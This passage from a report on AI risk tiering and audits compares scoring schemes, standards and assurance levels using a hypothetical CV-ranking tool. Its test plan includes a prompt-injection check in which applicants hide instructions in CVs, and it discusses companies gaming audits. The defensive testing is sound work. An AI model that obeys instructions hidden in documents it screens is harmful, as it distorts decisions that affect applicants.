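The deduction lowers a system's level only if its risk score is slightly above a boundary, at roughly 26–29%, 51–58% or 76–88% of the maximum. Even with excellent safeguards, a system that scores 70% stays at the same level, and one that scores above 88% stays at Level IV.

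A more serious weakness is that points from different areas are added together, so modest scores in other areas can dilute a severe effect. Impact, which covers rights, health, income and whether the harm is reversible, accounts for less than a third of the total, slightly less than data does. A system with the worst possible impact score and no points elsewhere would get 31% and be placed at Level II. No real system would score like that, because software with such effects would also collect points for its data and design.

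The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't describe. But on risk questions, a department that has never found out how its software uses protected characteristics could get a lower risk score than one that has looked into it.

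Outside experts can correct such answers, but only for some systems. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers should check the questionnaire and confirm the level before doing anything else. However, peer review is required only from Level II, so a system wrongly placed in Level I avoids the review that would have found the mistake. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage a claims workload, for example, lists a risk score of 30, Level I and "None" for peer review. That level may well be right, but the process did not require anyone independent to check it.

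### Severity times likelihood

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the simplest way to combine two numbers is to multiply them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the textbook formula, where P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E and s(E) is its severity:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

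Few organisations know the real probability of each harm, so people often rate severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. Very different risks can then get the same score. A breach that exposes all 40,000 applicants' CVs might get 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while emails that misspell applicants' names might get 1 and 5. Both products are 5, so the two risks would get equal priority.

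The ratings are only ranks, and the gap between two ranks can be large. Suppose the breach would cost €10 million and happen once a century, while each weekly batch of misspelt emails costs €10 of staff time. The expected cost of the breach is then €100,000 a year, almost 200 times the €520 for the emails.

Better numbers would help, but harms such as discrimination have no agreed monetary value. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission concluded it couldn't express effects on fundamental rights in money. They suggest ranking harms by severity instead, which seems workable. But a ranking shows only which harm is worse, not by how much, so the ranks shouldn't be multiplied.

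Probability is also hard to score, because it depends on what counts as the event. Suppose the ranking tool places one application in 500 far too low. For a single applicant, the probability is 0.2%, which suggests a 1 on the five-point scale. Over a year, the same error rate affects about 80 people, and the probability that it affects at least one is practically 100%, which is clearly a 5.

Assessors who benefit from a low tier can exploit this ambiguity, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". They point out that a provider who estimates probability only from observed events has a reason not to look for them. Nobody at the supermarket chain reads rejected applications, so it could truthfully report that it has never recorded a mistaken rejection.

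They favour assessing severity first, and estimating probability only for systems whose possible harm is severe enough. This order prevents an extreme but very unlikely harm from looking minor, as it can when severity is multiplied by probability. They argue that the AI Act already works this way, since Annex III lists uses with severe effects and probability matters only later, through the exemptions. The Commission's draft seems to leave less room for probability, because it allows no separate risk assessment beyond the four conditions. Still, the approach suits the ranking tool, whose risk register contains no likelihoods.

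### A more elaborate formula

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tried to improve on simple multiplication. They sorted more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 kinds of weakness, and they give each a score between 0 and 1. Likelihood (L) and impact (I) have a maximum of 5. With the settings in their worked examples, the formula is:

$$U = 1 - e^{-3LI/25}$$

$$\text{Score} = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R$$

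C stands for the sensitivity of the context, G for the strictness of regulation, T for technical exposure, E for exposure through deployment, such as public access, and R for the risk left after safeguards. A score is critical from 0.85, high from 0.70, moderate from 0.50 and low from 0.30.

For recruitment algorithms, Muhammad and colleagues suggest C = 0.85, G = 0.90, T = 0.75, E = 0.80 and R = 0.75. They rate discriminatory outcomes at 5 for both likelihood and impact, which makes U equal to 0.950. The score is then:

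$$0.333 + 0.128 + 0.135 + 0.075 + 0.080 + 0.113 \approx 0.863$$

That makes discrimination by the ranking tool a critical risk. The rating may be reasonable, but the formula has several problems. It still uses likelihood and impact only as a product, so 5 × 1 and 1 × 5 tie, at 0.688 for a recruitment algorithm. The other five terms add up to 0.53 on their own, so even a weakness with zero likelihood counts as moderate.

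The curve also flattens towards the top, so it doesn't amplify the most serious combinations as its designers say it does. Raising the product from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to U, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04. The likelihood rating is based on how often each kind of incident appears in a public database, which is weak evidence of how often this tool will fail in this company.

Muhammad and colleagues also run thousands of simulations with slightly different inputs, and the scores hardly change. In their example of a general-purpose assistant, the discrimination score has a standard deviation of 0.011. But they chose narrow ranges for the inputs, so the stability mostly reflects that choice and isn't evidence that the scores are right.

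### Averages and worst scores

Some frameworks set the tier by the worst score, because an average can hide a severe problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) does this for AI agents, systems that can plan and act with some independence. An assessor rates the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how far it can act alone, how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, as does full autonomy on a separate five-level scale. Otherwise, a single 2 puts it in the medium tier, and an agent that scores 1 on every dimension is normally low.

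In one of their examples, a system that supports human decisions gets eight 1s, three 2s, and a 3 for handling regulated data. The average is 17/12, or 1.42, which is below their 1.5 boundary between low and medium risk, but the worst-score rule makes the system high risk. The ranking tool would also be high risk under this rule, since CVs are full of personal data that the law protects.

The average is irrelevant because the highest score already separates low from medium. Liu and colleagues say the average helps to make this distinction, but an agent with only 1s always averages 1, and an agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score above 1.

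Letting the worst score decide has costs. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four come out high, three medium and none low, so the tiers may not do much to direct scarce auditors. One disputed rating can also decide everything. In the same illustrations, an agent that makes purchases and payments gets 1 for its authority to act, which is the rating for systems that only read or advise. Their own scale gives 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, and that rating would move the agent from medium to high. (Whether different assessors choose the same ratings is a separate problem.)

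They acknowledge that the rule may be too strict, but argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. This is convincing for severe harms, but less so for a feature such as long-term memory, which also gets a 3 and may be harmless. It would make more sense to let the worst harm score decide the tier and use the other dimensions to set priorities within it.

Worst-score rules can also miss risks that arise when components are combined. ARC gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member, so a group made up only of low-tier agents is rated low. But three low-risk modules can together form a ranking tool, so the Commission's approach of assessing the combined system is safer.

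### Thresholds for the largest developers

Lists of uses work badly for general-purpose models, because the same model might write a birthday poem or help someone attack a hospital's network. So lawmakers have also used thresholds that don't depend on how a model is used.

The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took to train the model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. For language models, a rough estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to:

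$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

This model exceeds the threshold, but a model half its size trained on the same data would not. California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold for frontier models, at 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and the figure is hard to dispute. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as engineers learn to get more from each operation. Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is almost no guide to the harm its model could do. A capability threshold, such as whether a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, is much closer to what people are worried about. To apply one, someone must first test the model,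 and a half-hearted test can miss the capability.

These thresholds don't change the ranking tool's tier. If the tool runs on a model above the EU threshold, the extra duties apply to the model's developer.

### Whether safeguards should lower the tier

Tiering rules differ in whether they count inherent risk or residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The table shows the ranking tool's tier under each rule and whether strong safeguards would change it.

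| Rule | Tier | Effect of strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk | None |
| Canada's questionnaire, if a federal agency used the tool | Level III | Level II, once mitigation reaches 62 points |
| CORTEX, for discriminatory outcomes | Critical (0.86) | High (0.81), if R falls from 0.75 to 0.40 |
| ARC | High | None, because the tool still needs personal data |

The European Commission takes the firmest position, saying that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and so has no effect on whether a use counts as high-risk. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by promising oversight. Human involvement can matter for the exemptions, but only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory.

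The best argument for this position is that the tier decides how carefully anyone will check the safeguards. If untested safeguards can lower the tier, the systems with the most exaggerated claims get the least scrutiny. Human review is also easy to promise and, as the CV-screening experiments suggest, often weak. The supermarket chain could say that recruiters make every final choice, while its software rejects three quarters of applicants before a recruiter sees them. ARC has a similar loophole because it gives an agent the lowest autonomy rating if a person must approve every action. The ranking tool stays in the high tier only because of its data.

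There is also a good case for giving credit for safeguards, because they make a system less dangerous and a company has less reason to invest in them if the rule ignores them. Auditors' time is scarce, and spending it on a well-controlled system may leave a poorly controlled one unexamined. As a compromise, Canada limits the credit to 15% and gives it only to systems that earn most of the available mitigation points. Departments also can't count the same effort twice, because carrying out the measures that a level requires doesn't lower that level. Only a new assessment with updated information can change it.

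Inherent risk seems the better basis for the tier, because at that stage an assessor has mostly promises about how risk will be reduced. Residual risk can be considered later, when there is evidence. The AI Act broadly follows this order. Gasiola and colleagues explain that providers of high-risk systems must reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but that doing so doesn't take the system out of the high-risk class.

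A provider that wants a lower tier should therefore change what the system does. If the ranking tool stopped scoring people and only sorted applications by shop and shift, it would plausibly count as performing a narrow procedural task, and its safety would no longer depend on a recruiter noticing a bad ranking in under a minute.

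## Criteria, depth and access for each tier

The ranking tool belongs in a high tier, so it needs a strict assessment. The auditor still has to decide what to check, how thoroughly, and what information to ask for. Published frameworks offer plenty of things to check but much less guidance on what result is good enough.

### Turning a principle into a criterion

"Humans should stay in control" is a principle that almost everyone accepts and nobody can audit, because two auditors could look at the same tool and reasonably disagree about it. The AI Act is more specific. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. To make that checkable, an auditor has to settle five things. For the ranking tool, with invented numbers, they might be:

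| Part | Override of the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Recruiters can put any applicant on the phone list, whatever the score, and do so when a score is plainly wrong |
| Control | An override button for every recruiter, access to all 2,000 applications, and time to use both |
| Audit procedure | Log in as an ordinary recruiter and try 40 overrides, half of them below the cut-off; then slip 60 deliberately misranked applications into normal work |
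| Evidence | Software logs, phone lists before and after, time spent on each application |
| Pass condition | All 40 overrides reach the final phone list, and recruiters correct at least 54 of the 60 misranked applications |

The tool would fail almost immediately as the supermarket chain runs it now, because recruiters can't override the ranking of applications they never see. An auditor who checked only that the software had an override button would pass it.

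The pass condition needs the most care. Suppose the chain wants recruiters to catch at least 80% of bad rankings. If the pass mark is 48 out of 60, which is exactly 80%, recruiters who really catch only 75% would reach it by luck about 23% of the time. With a pass mark of 54, recruiters who catch exactly 80% would pass only about 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that they do better than that. The stricter mark would also fail most teams that catch 85%, and only a longer trial would reduce both kinds of mistake. The chain and the auditor should agree on the target, the pass mark and the length of the trial before anyone sees the results.

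Frameworks rarely go this far. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework that companies can apply to their own systems, divides 11 principles into desired outcomes, the steps that should achieve them, and the evidence for each step. The company answers yes, no or not applicable. One item calls for logs of the system's recommendations, including whether a person accepted or rejected them, which an auditor of overrides needs. However, the company can answer yes if the logs exist, even if they show that recruiters accepted every recommendation. Under another item, the company runs the same input several times and checks that the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts. Because the owner sets the pass mark, two companies that answer yes may have met very different standards.

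*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how to grade the risk that a language model reveals personal data someone has given it. It uses published test results for an early version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when simply asked, 51% after seeing one example of such a disclosure, and 84% after three. On the taxonomy's severity scale, which goes up to 5, these rates score 1, 4 and 5. The worst score determines the grade, so the result is an E, the lowest. Using the average rate of 45% would have hidden the most useful finding, that the model reliably protected the addresses only when the prompt contained no examples.

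Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing firm Eticas, also set different thresholds depending on how the leak happens. A model reaches severity 5 if it reveals data from the conversation in 60% of trials, but the threshold is 30% for data it memorised in training, because the user has no idea that this data is exposed. Setting a lower threshold for memorised data is sensible, though someone else might have chosen 20% or 40%. They call these thresholds a first attempt and publish them for this one example, but they keep most of the others private, so outsiders can't check those.

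### What the main frameworks cover

Frameworks that look similar often examine different things. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation has a working system for managing AI, with policies, responsibilities, impact assessments and reviews, and an outside body can certify that it does. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023, is also mainly about how organisations work. It is voluntary and groups their tasks under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024, but it doesn't issue certificates for either document.

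AIUC-1 certifies one type of product, AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls, a yearly audit and quarterly technical retests. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes adversarial testing combined with a structured audit, in which BSI, a British certification company, examines the customer's policies and operational controls. Sensiba, an American audit firm, says that auditors also review the code, settings and logs of the running product, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it is certified. Certifying the product is closer to what a buyer wants to know than certifying the provider's management, although both firms earn money from the scheme they describe. It is doubtful that the ranking tool counts as an agent.

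The NAO catalogue gives public auditors checklists for governance, data, model development, evaluation before deployment, change control and live operation. Most of the audit offices behind it had already worked together on *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a white paper led by Norway's audit office that suggested an earlier version of it. The section on change control is particularly useful for the ranking tool, because the provider can change the model without asking the chain.

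With so many frameworks, auditors risk repeating work. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 published lists of AI risks. Their own list links 70 kinds of risk to 18 other frameworks, which saves work because one test for leaked personal data can count as evidence under seven of those frameworks. However, some links are loose. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the link from personal data leaks to the AI Act "narrow" because it concerns only the Act's clause on attacks against confidentiality, so a good result on the test would cover a small part of what the Act requires.

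| Framework | What it examines | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certificate for the organisation |
| European harmonised standards | The AI Act's requirements for providers and their systems | A legal presumption of compliance, so far only for quality management |
| NIST framework | How an organisation handles AI risks | Voluntary guidance |
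| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | A certificate for the agent |
| AI Verify | A system, against 11 principles | A completed checklist with test results |
| NAO catalogue | AI in public bodies, from design to live use | Checklists for auditors |
| Taxonomy by Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Separate risks of a system | Definitions, links to other frameworks and, in Eticas's own audits, grades |

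### Why a certified management system doesn't make a product safe

Suppose the provider of the ranking tool has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The provider's procedure requires staff to assess the tool's effects on applicants, record what they find and have a senior manager decide whether the risk is acceptable. The staff find that the tool ranks people with career breaks far too low. They record this, and the manager accepts the risk because a big customer is waiting. An auditor could renew the certificate because everyone followed the procedure, even though the tool would still harm parents and carers.

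This can happen because a management standard requires a company to have a decision-making process but mostly doesn't dictate the decisions. The certificate also covers the provider, whereas the supermarket chain sets the cut-off and the hourly target. Certification is still worth having, since a company without any procedure is even less likely to find the problem.

The AI Act treats the provider's quality management system and the AI system itself as separate things to assess. *Annex VI*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act's rules for self-assessment, lists three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring of the system after sale match the documentation. A management certificate could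 help with the first check, but it can't replace the second.

### Europe's unfinished standards

The only harmonised standard available in December 2026, EN 18286, covers quality management and doesn't specify how accurate or fair a high-risk system must be. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN-CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, says the standard will help companies show that they comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology rules, the bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and it became applicable on 14 October.

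The gap between these dates reflects the last step in the process. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law. Companies that follow the standard get the presumption of compliance only once the EU's Official Journal lists it, not as soon as it is published. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

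The draft standards on risk management and cybersecurity, which matter more for the product itself, went out for national comments and votes in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* show. The cybersecurity standard's catalogue entry lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. The quality management standard took a little under a year from the start of the comment and voting stage to legal effect. At the same pace, the two drafts would take effect in spring 2027, roughly eight months before the duties for hiring tools begin. That is enough time for a provider that has already started preparing, but probably not for others.

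The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work on AI standards. A draft normally needs a second, formal vote, but CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that AI standards can skip it if the first vote is positive, and that the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version. This saves months, but the first version may contain mistakes that someone has already pointed out. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more transparency in how the bodies develop these standards.

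Until more standards are available, an auditor of the ranking tool has official criteria for how the provider should organise its work, but must choose criteria for accuracy, bias and human override from other sources and explain the choice.

### What a tier changes

A system's risk tier can affect who assesses it, how deeply they examine it, who must approve it and how often the assessment is repeated. Under the AI Act, who assesses a high-risk system depends on more than its tier. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the provision on conformity assessment, sets out separate routes for different high-risk systems.

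Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. Providers of biometric systems may do so only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's alternative specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must examine both the management system and the technical documentation. Biometric providers would currently need this outside assessment, because the published standard covers quality management and the rule concerns the requirements for the system itself.

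When standards are missing, a biometric system gets more outside scrutiny, but a hiring tool's provider still assesses itself against its own reading of the law. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies, which may be the harder condition to meet.

The amended law, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, but they must still reach the level of protection the Act requires. That requirement matters to applicants because a company with ten employees can rank as many people as a company with ten thousand.

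Canada's directive on automated decisions increases the duties more steadily. Peer review begins at Level II with at least one expert, and Level IV requires at least two. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department's most senior official approves a Level III system, while Level IV needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. In the example of the subsidised training course, one more consultation would add the mitigation point that lowers the system from Level III to Level II, which is a small change to justify removing the duty to have a person make the final decision.

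### How banks and medical regulators do it

Banks had tiers for their models long before the AI Act. SR 11-7, guidance issued by American supervisors in 2011, popularised "effective challenge", in which competent people who didn't build a model examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. The Bank of England's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. It expects them to keep a list of all their models and assign each a tier based on its importance and complexity. An independent validation team checks models in higher tiers more thoroughly and more often, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole arrangement.

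The validators are usually the bank's own employees, so this isn't a third-party audit. It would still be a clear improvement for the ranking tool, because nobody at the supermarket chain currently has the job of challenging it, and under the AI Act the provider's assessors could be the people who wrote the code.

Medical device law requires outside assessment earlier. In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A hospital's sepsis warning tool would probably be Class IIb or III. Manufacturers can usually declare for themselves that a Class I device complies, but from Class IIa upwards they must involve a notified body, which returns for regular inspections. In the United States, manufacturers must show that most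 devices in the middle class are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while devices in the highest class generally need their own clinical evidence.

The AI Act adds its requirements to the existing European medical device assessment, so that one notified body can handle both. Under the 2026 amendment, notified bodies that already assess these devices must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties start. To reduce duplication, the Commission must also specify by August 2027 where AI Act duties can be limited because product law already protects people equally well, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The medical device rules may also change, since the Commission proposed simplifying them in December 2025.

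Much of the difference between these regimes and the hiring rules probably arose because device regulators already had assessors, test methods and inspection schedules when AI arrived, whereas nobody had been inspecting recruitment.

### What the auditor gets to see

How deep an audit can go depends heavily on the auditor's access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and see the outputs, but can't look inside. For the ranking tool, the auditor could submit 500 pairs of CVs, with the two CVs in each pair identical except that one includes a two-year career break. If the CVs with the break score lower, the auditor has found a problem but still doesn't know its cause.

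Grey-box access lets the auditor see part of the system. The auditor might read the instructions that the provider gives the language model and find a line telling it to reward "continuous experience". Logs and version records would show whether the chain is using the tool that passed the tests. White-box access means full access to the model and its internal calculations. The auditor could then examine how the model represents a career break, or retrain a copy without the suspicious data and compare the scores.

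The boundaries between these terms are loose. The basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose for leading AI developers uses what they call black-box access, but it includes several versions of the model, its written reasoning, the scores behind its choice of words, and the ability to switch safety filters off. That is more than many auditors of ordinary products get. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see instead of relying on a label such as "black-box".

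A provider may also lack the access an auditor needs. If the ranking tool runs on a language model rented from a large AI developer, the provider has only black-box access to that model. The amended AI Act requires a written agreement between the two companies on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but it is unclear how much a small hiring-software company can obtain this way from one of the world's largest technology firms.

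The auditor also needs access to the supermarket chain's settings, records and staff. Both companies have good reason to be careful, because an auditor could leak trade secrets or applicants' data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or in secure digital environments, which should also stop the company from watching the tests and preparing for them next time. Researchers have tried one such environment with the AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production. If a company refuses access without justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

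### Risk tier and assurance level

A high risk tier doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. The ranking tool is high-risk, but the law will require only an assessment by its own provider. People easily confuse the two because a sensible regulator would give the riskiest systems the most thorough audits. Someone who hears that a "high-risk system passed its conformity assessment" may therefore imagine something much more rigorous than a self-assessment.

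Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues extend this distinction to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), written for the largest AI developers. They estimated the readiness dates in January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal information about one system | The auditor's own tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now; early pilots done |
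| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box; safety documents, decision records, incident reports | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, comparing written policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
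| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full, including hardware and tamper-evident logs | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, hardware checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. This can catch dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or a policy that obviously doesn't match the documents, but it can't establish whether staff follow the policy. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and confirms that the tested model is the one in use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but a determined fraud could still succeed.

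An auditor at AAL-3 can examine the whole company and would catch most concealment. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company may be actively trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They deliberately leave open who should need the higher levels.

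A small hiring-software company couldn't pay these prices, but an auditor would also have far less to examine. The ranking tool has one main use, and the auditor wouldn't need to test whether it can help to build a biological weapon. The audit report could still easily state an assurance level, even if the exact procedures differ. It could say, for example, that the auditor tested the chain's real settings for six weeks with grey-box access but didn't look for deliberate deception by the provider.

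### A minimum for each tier

The table below is a synthesis of these approaches and doesn't reproduce any single framework or law. For the ranking tool it asks for more than the AI Act does, because neither the provider nor the chain has much incentive to look for mistaken rejections. It asks for grey-box access because black-box tests alone can't confirm that the chain is using the version the auditor tested. (Who qualifies as an independent auditor is a separate question.)

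| Tier and example | Who assesses | Minimum depth and access | Who approves | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a photo booth's smile detector | The provider | A short list of possible harms and a few black-box tests | The product manager | When the purpose or users change |
| Medium: a chatbot that answers shoppers' questions | Employees outside the team that built or runs it | Black-box tests with the real settings, and a review of the main documents | A department head | Every two years and after major changes |
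| High: the ranking tool | A third party | Grey-box access, tests with the deployer's settings, and records and interviews at both companies | A senior executive who can stop the system | Every year and after major changes, with monitoring in between |
| Largest AI developers | A third party | AAL-1, or AAL-2 for the most advanced | The board | Before major releases and at least yearly, with continuous monitoring where possible |

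## Testing before deployment

The ranking tool's tier requires tests with the supermarket chain's own settings. The auditor plans them from the risk register. For each scenario, the auditor fixes a test, a metric, a limit and a sample size before running any tests.

### A test plan for the ranking tool

The limits below are invented, but a real plan should be about as specific.

| Scenario | Test | Metric | Limit | Sample |
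|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool marks down career breaks | Score pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year break | Net share of pairs in which the break costs the applicant a place above the cut-off | At most 2% | 500 pairs |
| Qualified applicants fall below the cut-off | Recruiters read random rejected applications without seeing the scores | Share that deserved a call | At most 3% | 300 applications |
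| One group gets through less often | Score a year of past applications | Impact ratio | At least 0.80 | 40,000 applications |
| Recruiters go along with bad rankings | Plant misranked applications in normal work | Number that recruiters correct | At least 54 | 60 planted applications |
| An update changes who gets through | Run one past round through the old and new versions | Places in the top 500 that change hands | At most 25, with a reason for each | 2,000 applications |
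| The software loses part of a CV | Compare each CV with the text the model received | Share of CVs with missing text | At most 1% | 300 CVs |
| An applicant hides instructions in a CV | Add hidden text to CVs that normally rank low | CVs that rise above the cut-off | None | 100 CVs, several wordings |

The tool passes the failure-rate tests only if its rates stay within the limit after an allowance for chance. Some scenarios can't be tested before launch. For example, the register lists the risk that updates may lead the tool to favour applicants who soon leave, and nobody can observe that until months after hiring. The test in the table can only show that the ranking has changed.

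Limits need to be set before testing because almost any result looks acceptable to someone who wants to launch. For example, in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), a sample report on a mock credit-risk model, the share of one type of prediction that turned out wrong differed by 4 percentage points between two gender groups. The report recommends no further action if the company considers the difference negligible and acceptable, which it probably will if it has already seen the figure.

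Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and to protect the criteria against gaming. For the ranking tool, the auditor could tell the provider about the test on career breaks but keep the 500 pairs of CVs secret, so that the provider can't adjust the tool to those particular CVs.

### Test data and Singapore's pilots

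Ready-made test data rarely suit a particular system. Between February and May 2025, Singapore paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Under the rules described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, an outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model inside it, and the application had to be live or being prepared for launch. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check whether public-facing applications would produce harmful content. They mostly used data made for the specific use, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual cases.

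A permanent sandbox followed the pilot. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, 2026), and the latest group included a hiring assistant and a tool that tells job seekers how well they fit a vacancy. In *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), AI Verify Foundation asks participants to publish their test design, metrics and the thresholds that separate good results from bad, which other companies can then copy. The results stay confidential between the tester and the company.

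The chain's old applications are the most realistic test data for the ranking tool. But they contain personal information, and the hiring decisions attached to them may reflect earlier recruiters' biases, so those decisions are a poor standard for judging the tool's rankings. Made-up CVs avoid both problems and let the tester change one detail at a time, although they tend to be tidier than real ones. It makes sense to measure failure rates on old applications and to use made-up CVs for the pairs.

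### Testing the configuration that will run

The test must use the configuration that the chain will deploy, including the model version, the model's instructions, the CV-reading software, the cut-off, and job descriptions written by the chain's own staff. If the provider tests the tool on neat Word files, but a third of the chain's applicants send phone photos of paper CVs, the tool could get a perfect result without the test revealing its most common failure.

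If a provider rents its model from a large AI developer and its software requests the latest version, the developer can replace the model between the test and the launch. The provider should request an exact version instead. With little extra work, it can also save 50 scored applications and score them again on launch day. If the scores differ by more than they did between repeated runs of the test, something has changed.

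Another team can repeat the test only if the testers keep good records. The *AI Verify Testing Framework* asks companies to record the code version, parameters, training settings and source data for each version of a model, and to log when and how they deployed it. For the ranking tool, a second team would need at least:

- the version of every component, and the date of the test
- the exact instructions to the model and its settings, including temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words
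- the test data, and an account of how the testers made or selected them
- the random seeds, which are the starting numbers from which a program generates its "random" choices
- the scoring rules, including the version and instructions of any AI model that graded the results
- every raw output, including runs that the testers excluded, with the reason

Reusing the same random seed normally makes a program repeat the same choices, but a model on a remote server may still answer differently, and developers eventually withdraw old versions. Saving the raw outputs is the best safeguard, because a second team can regrade them even if it can't reproduce them.

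### What the number of trials can show

Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the chain's CVs at random, compares each with the text that reached the model, and finds nothing missing. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

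The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, or 400 of the chain's 40,000 applications a year. The tool only just meets the 1% limit in the test plan, and a single damaged CV would have made it miss. To lower the bound to 40 applications a year, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean trials. For failures that are rare and severe, testing alone quickly becomes impractical, and the auditor has to rely on controls as well.

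The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the tool will be used on. A tester who takes 30 CVs and rewords each one ten times has 300 trials. But if the tool treats all ten versions of a CV alike, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%, or 4,000 applications a year. This mistake is easy to make when a computer can quickly produce thousands of variations.

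Most tests find some failures. Say recruiters read 300 random applications from below the cut-off and decide that 6 of them, or 2%, deserved a call. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small rates, gives the range of true rates compatible with this result. With p̂ for the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

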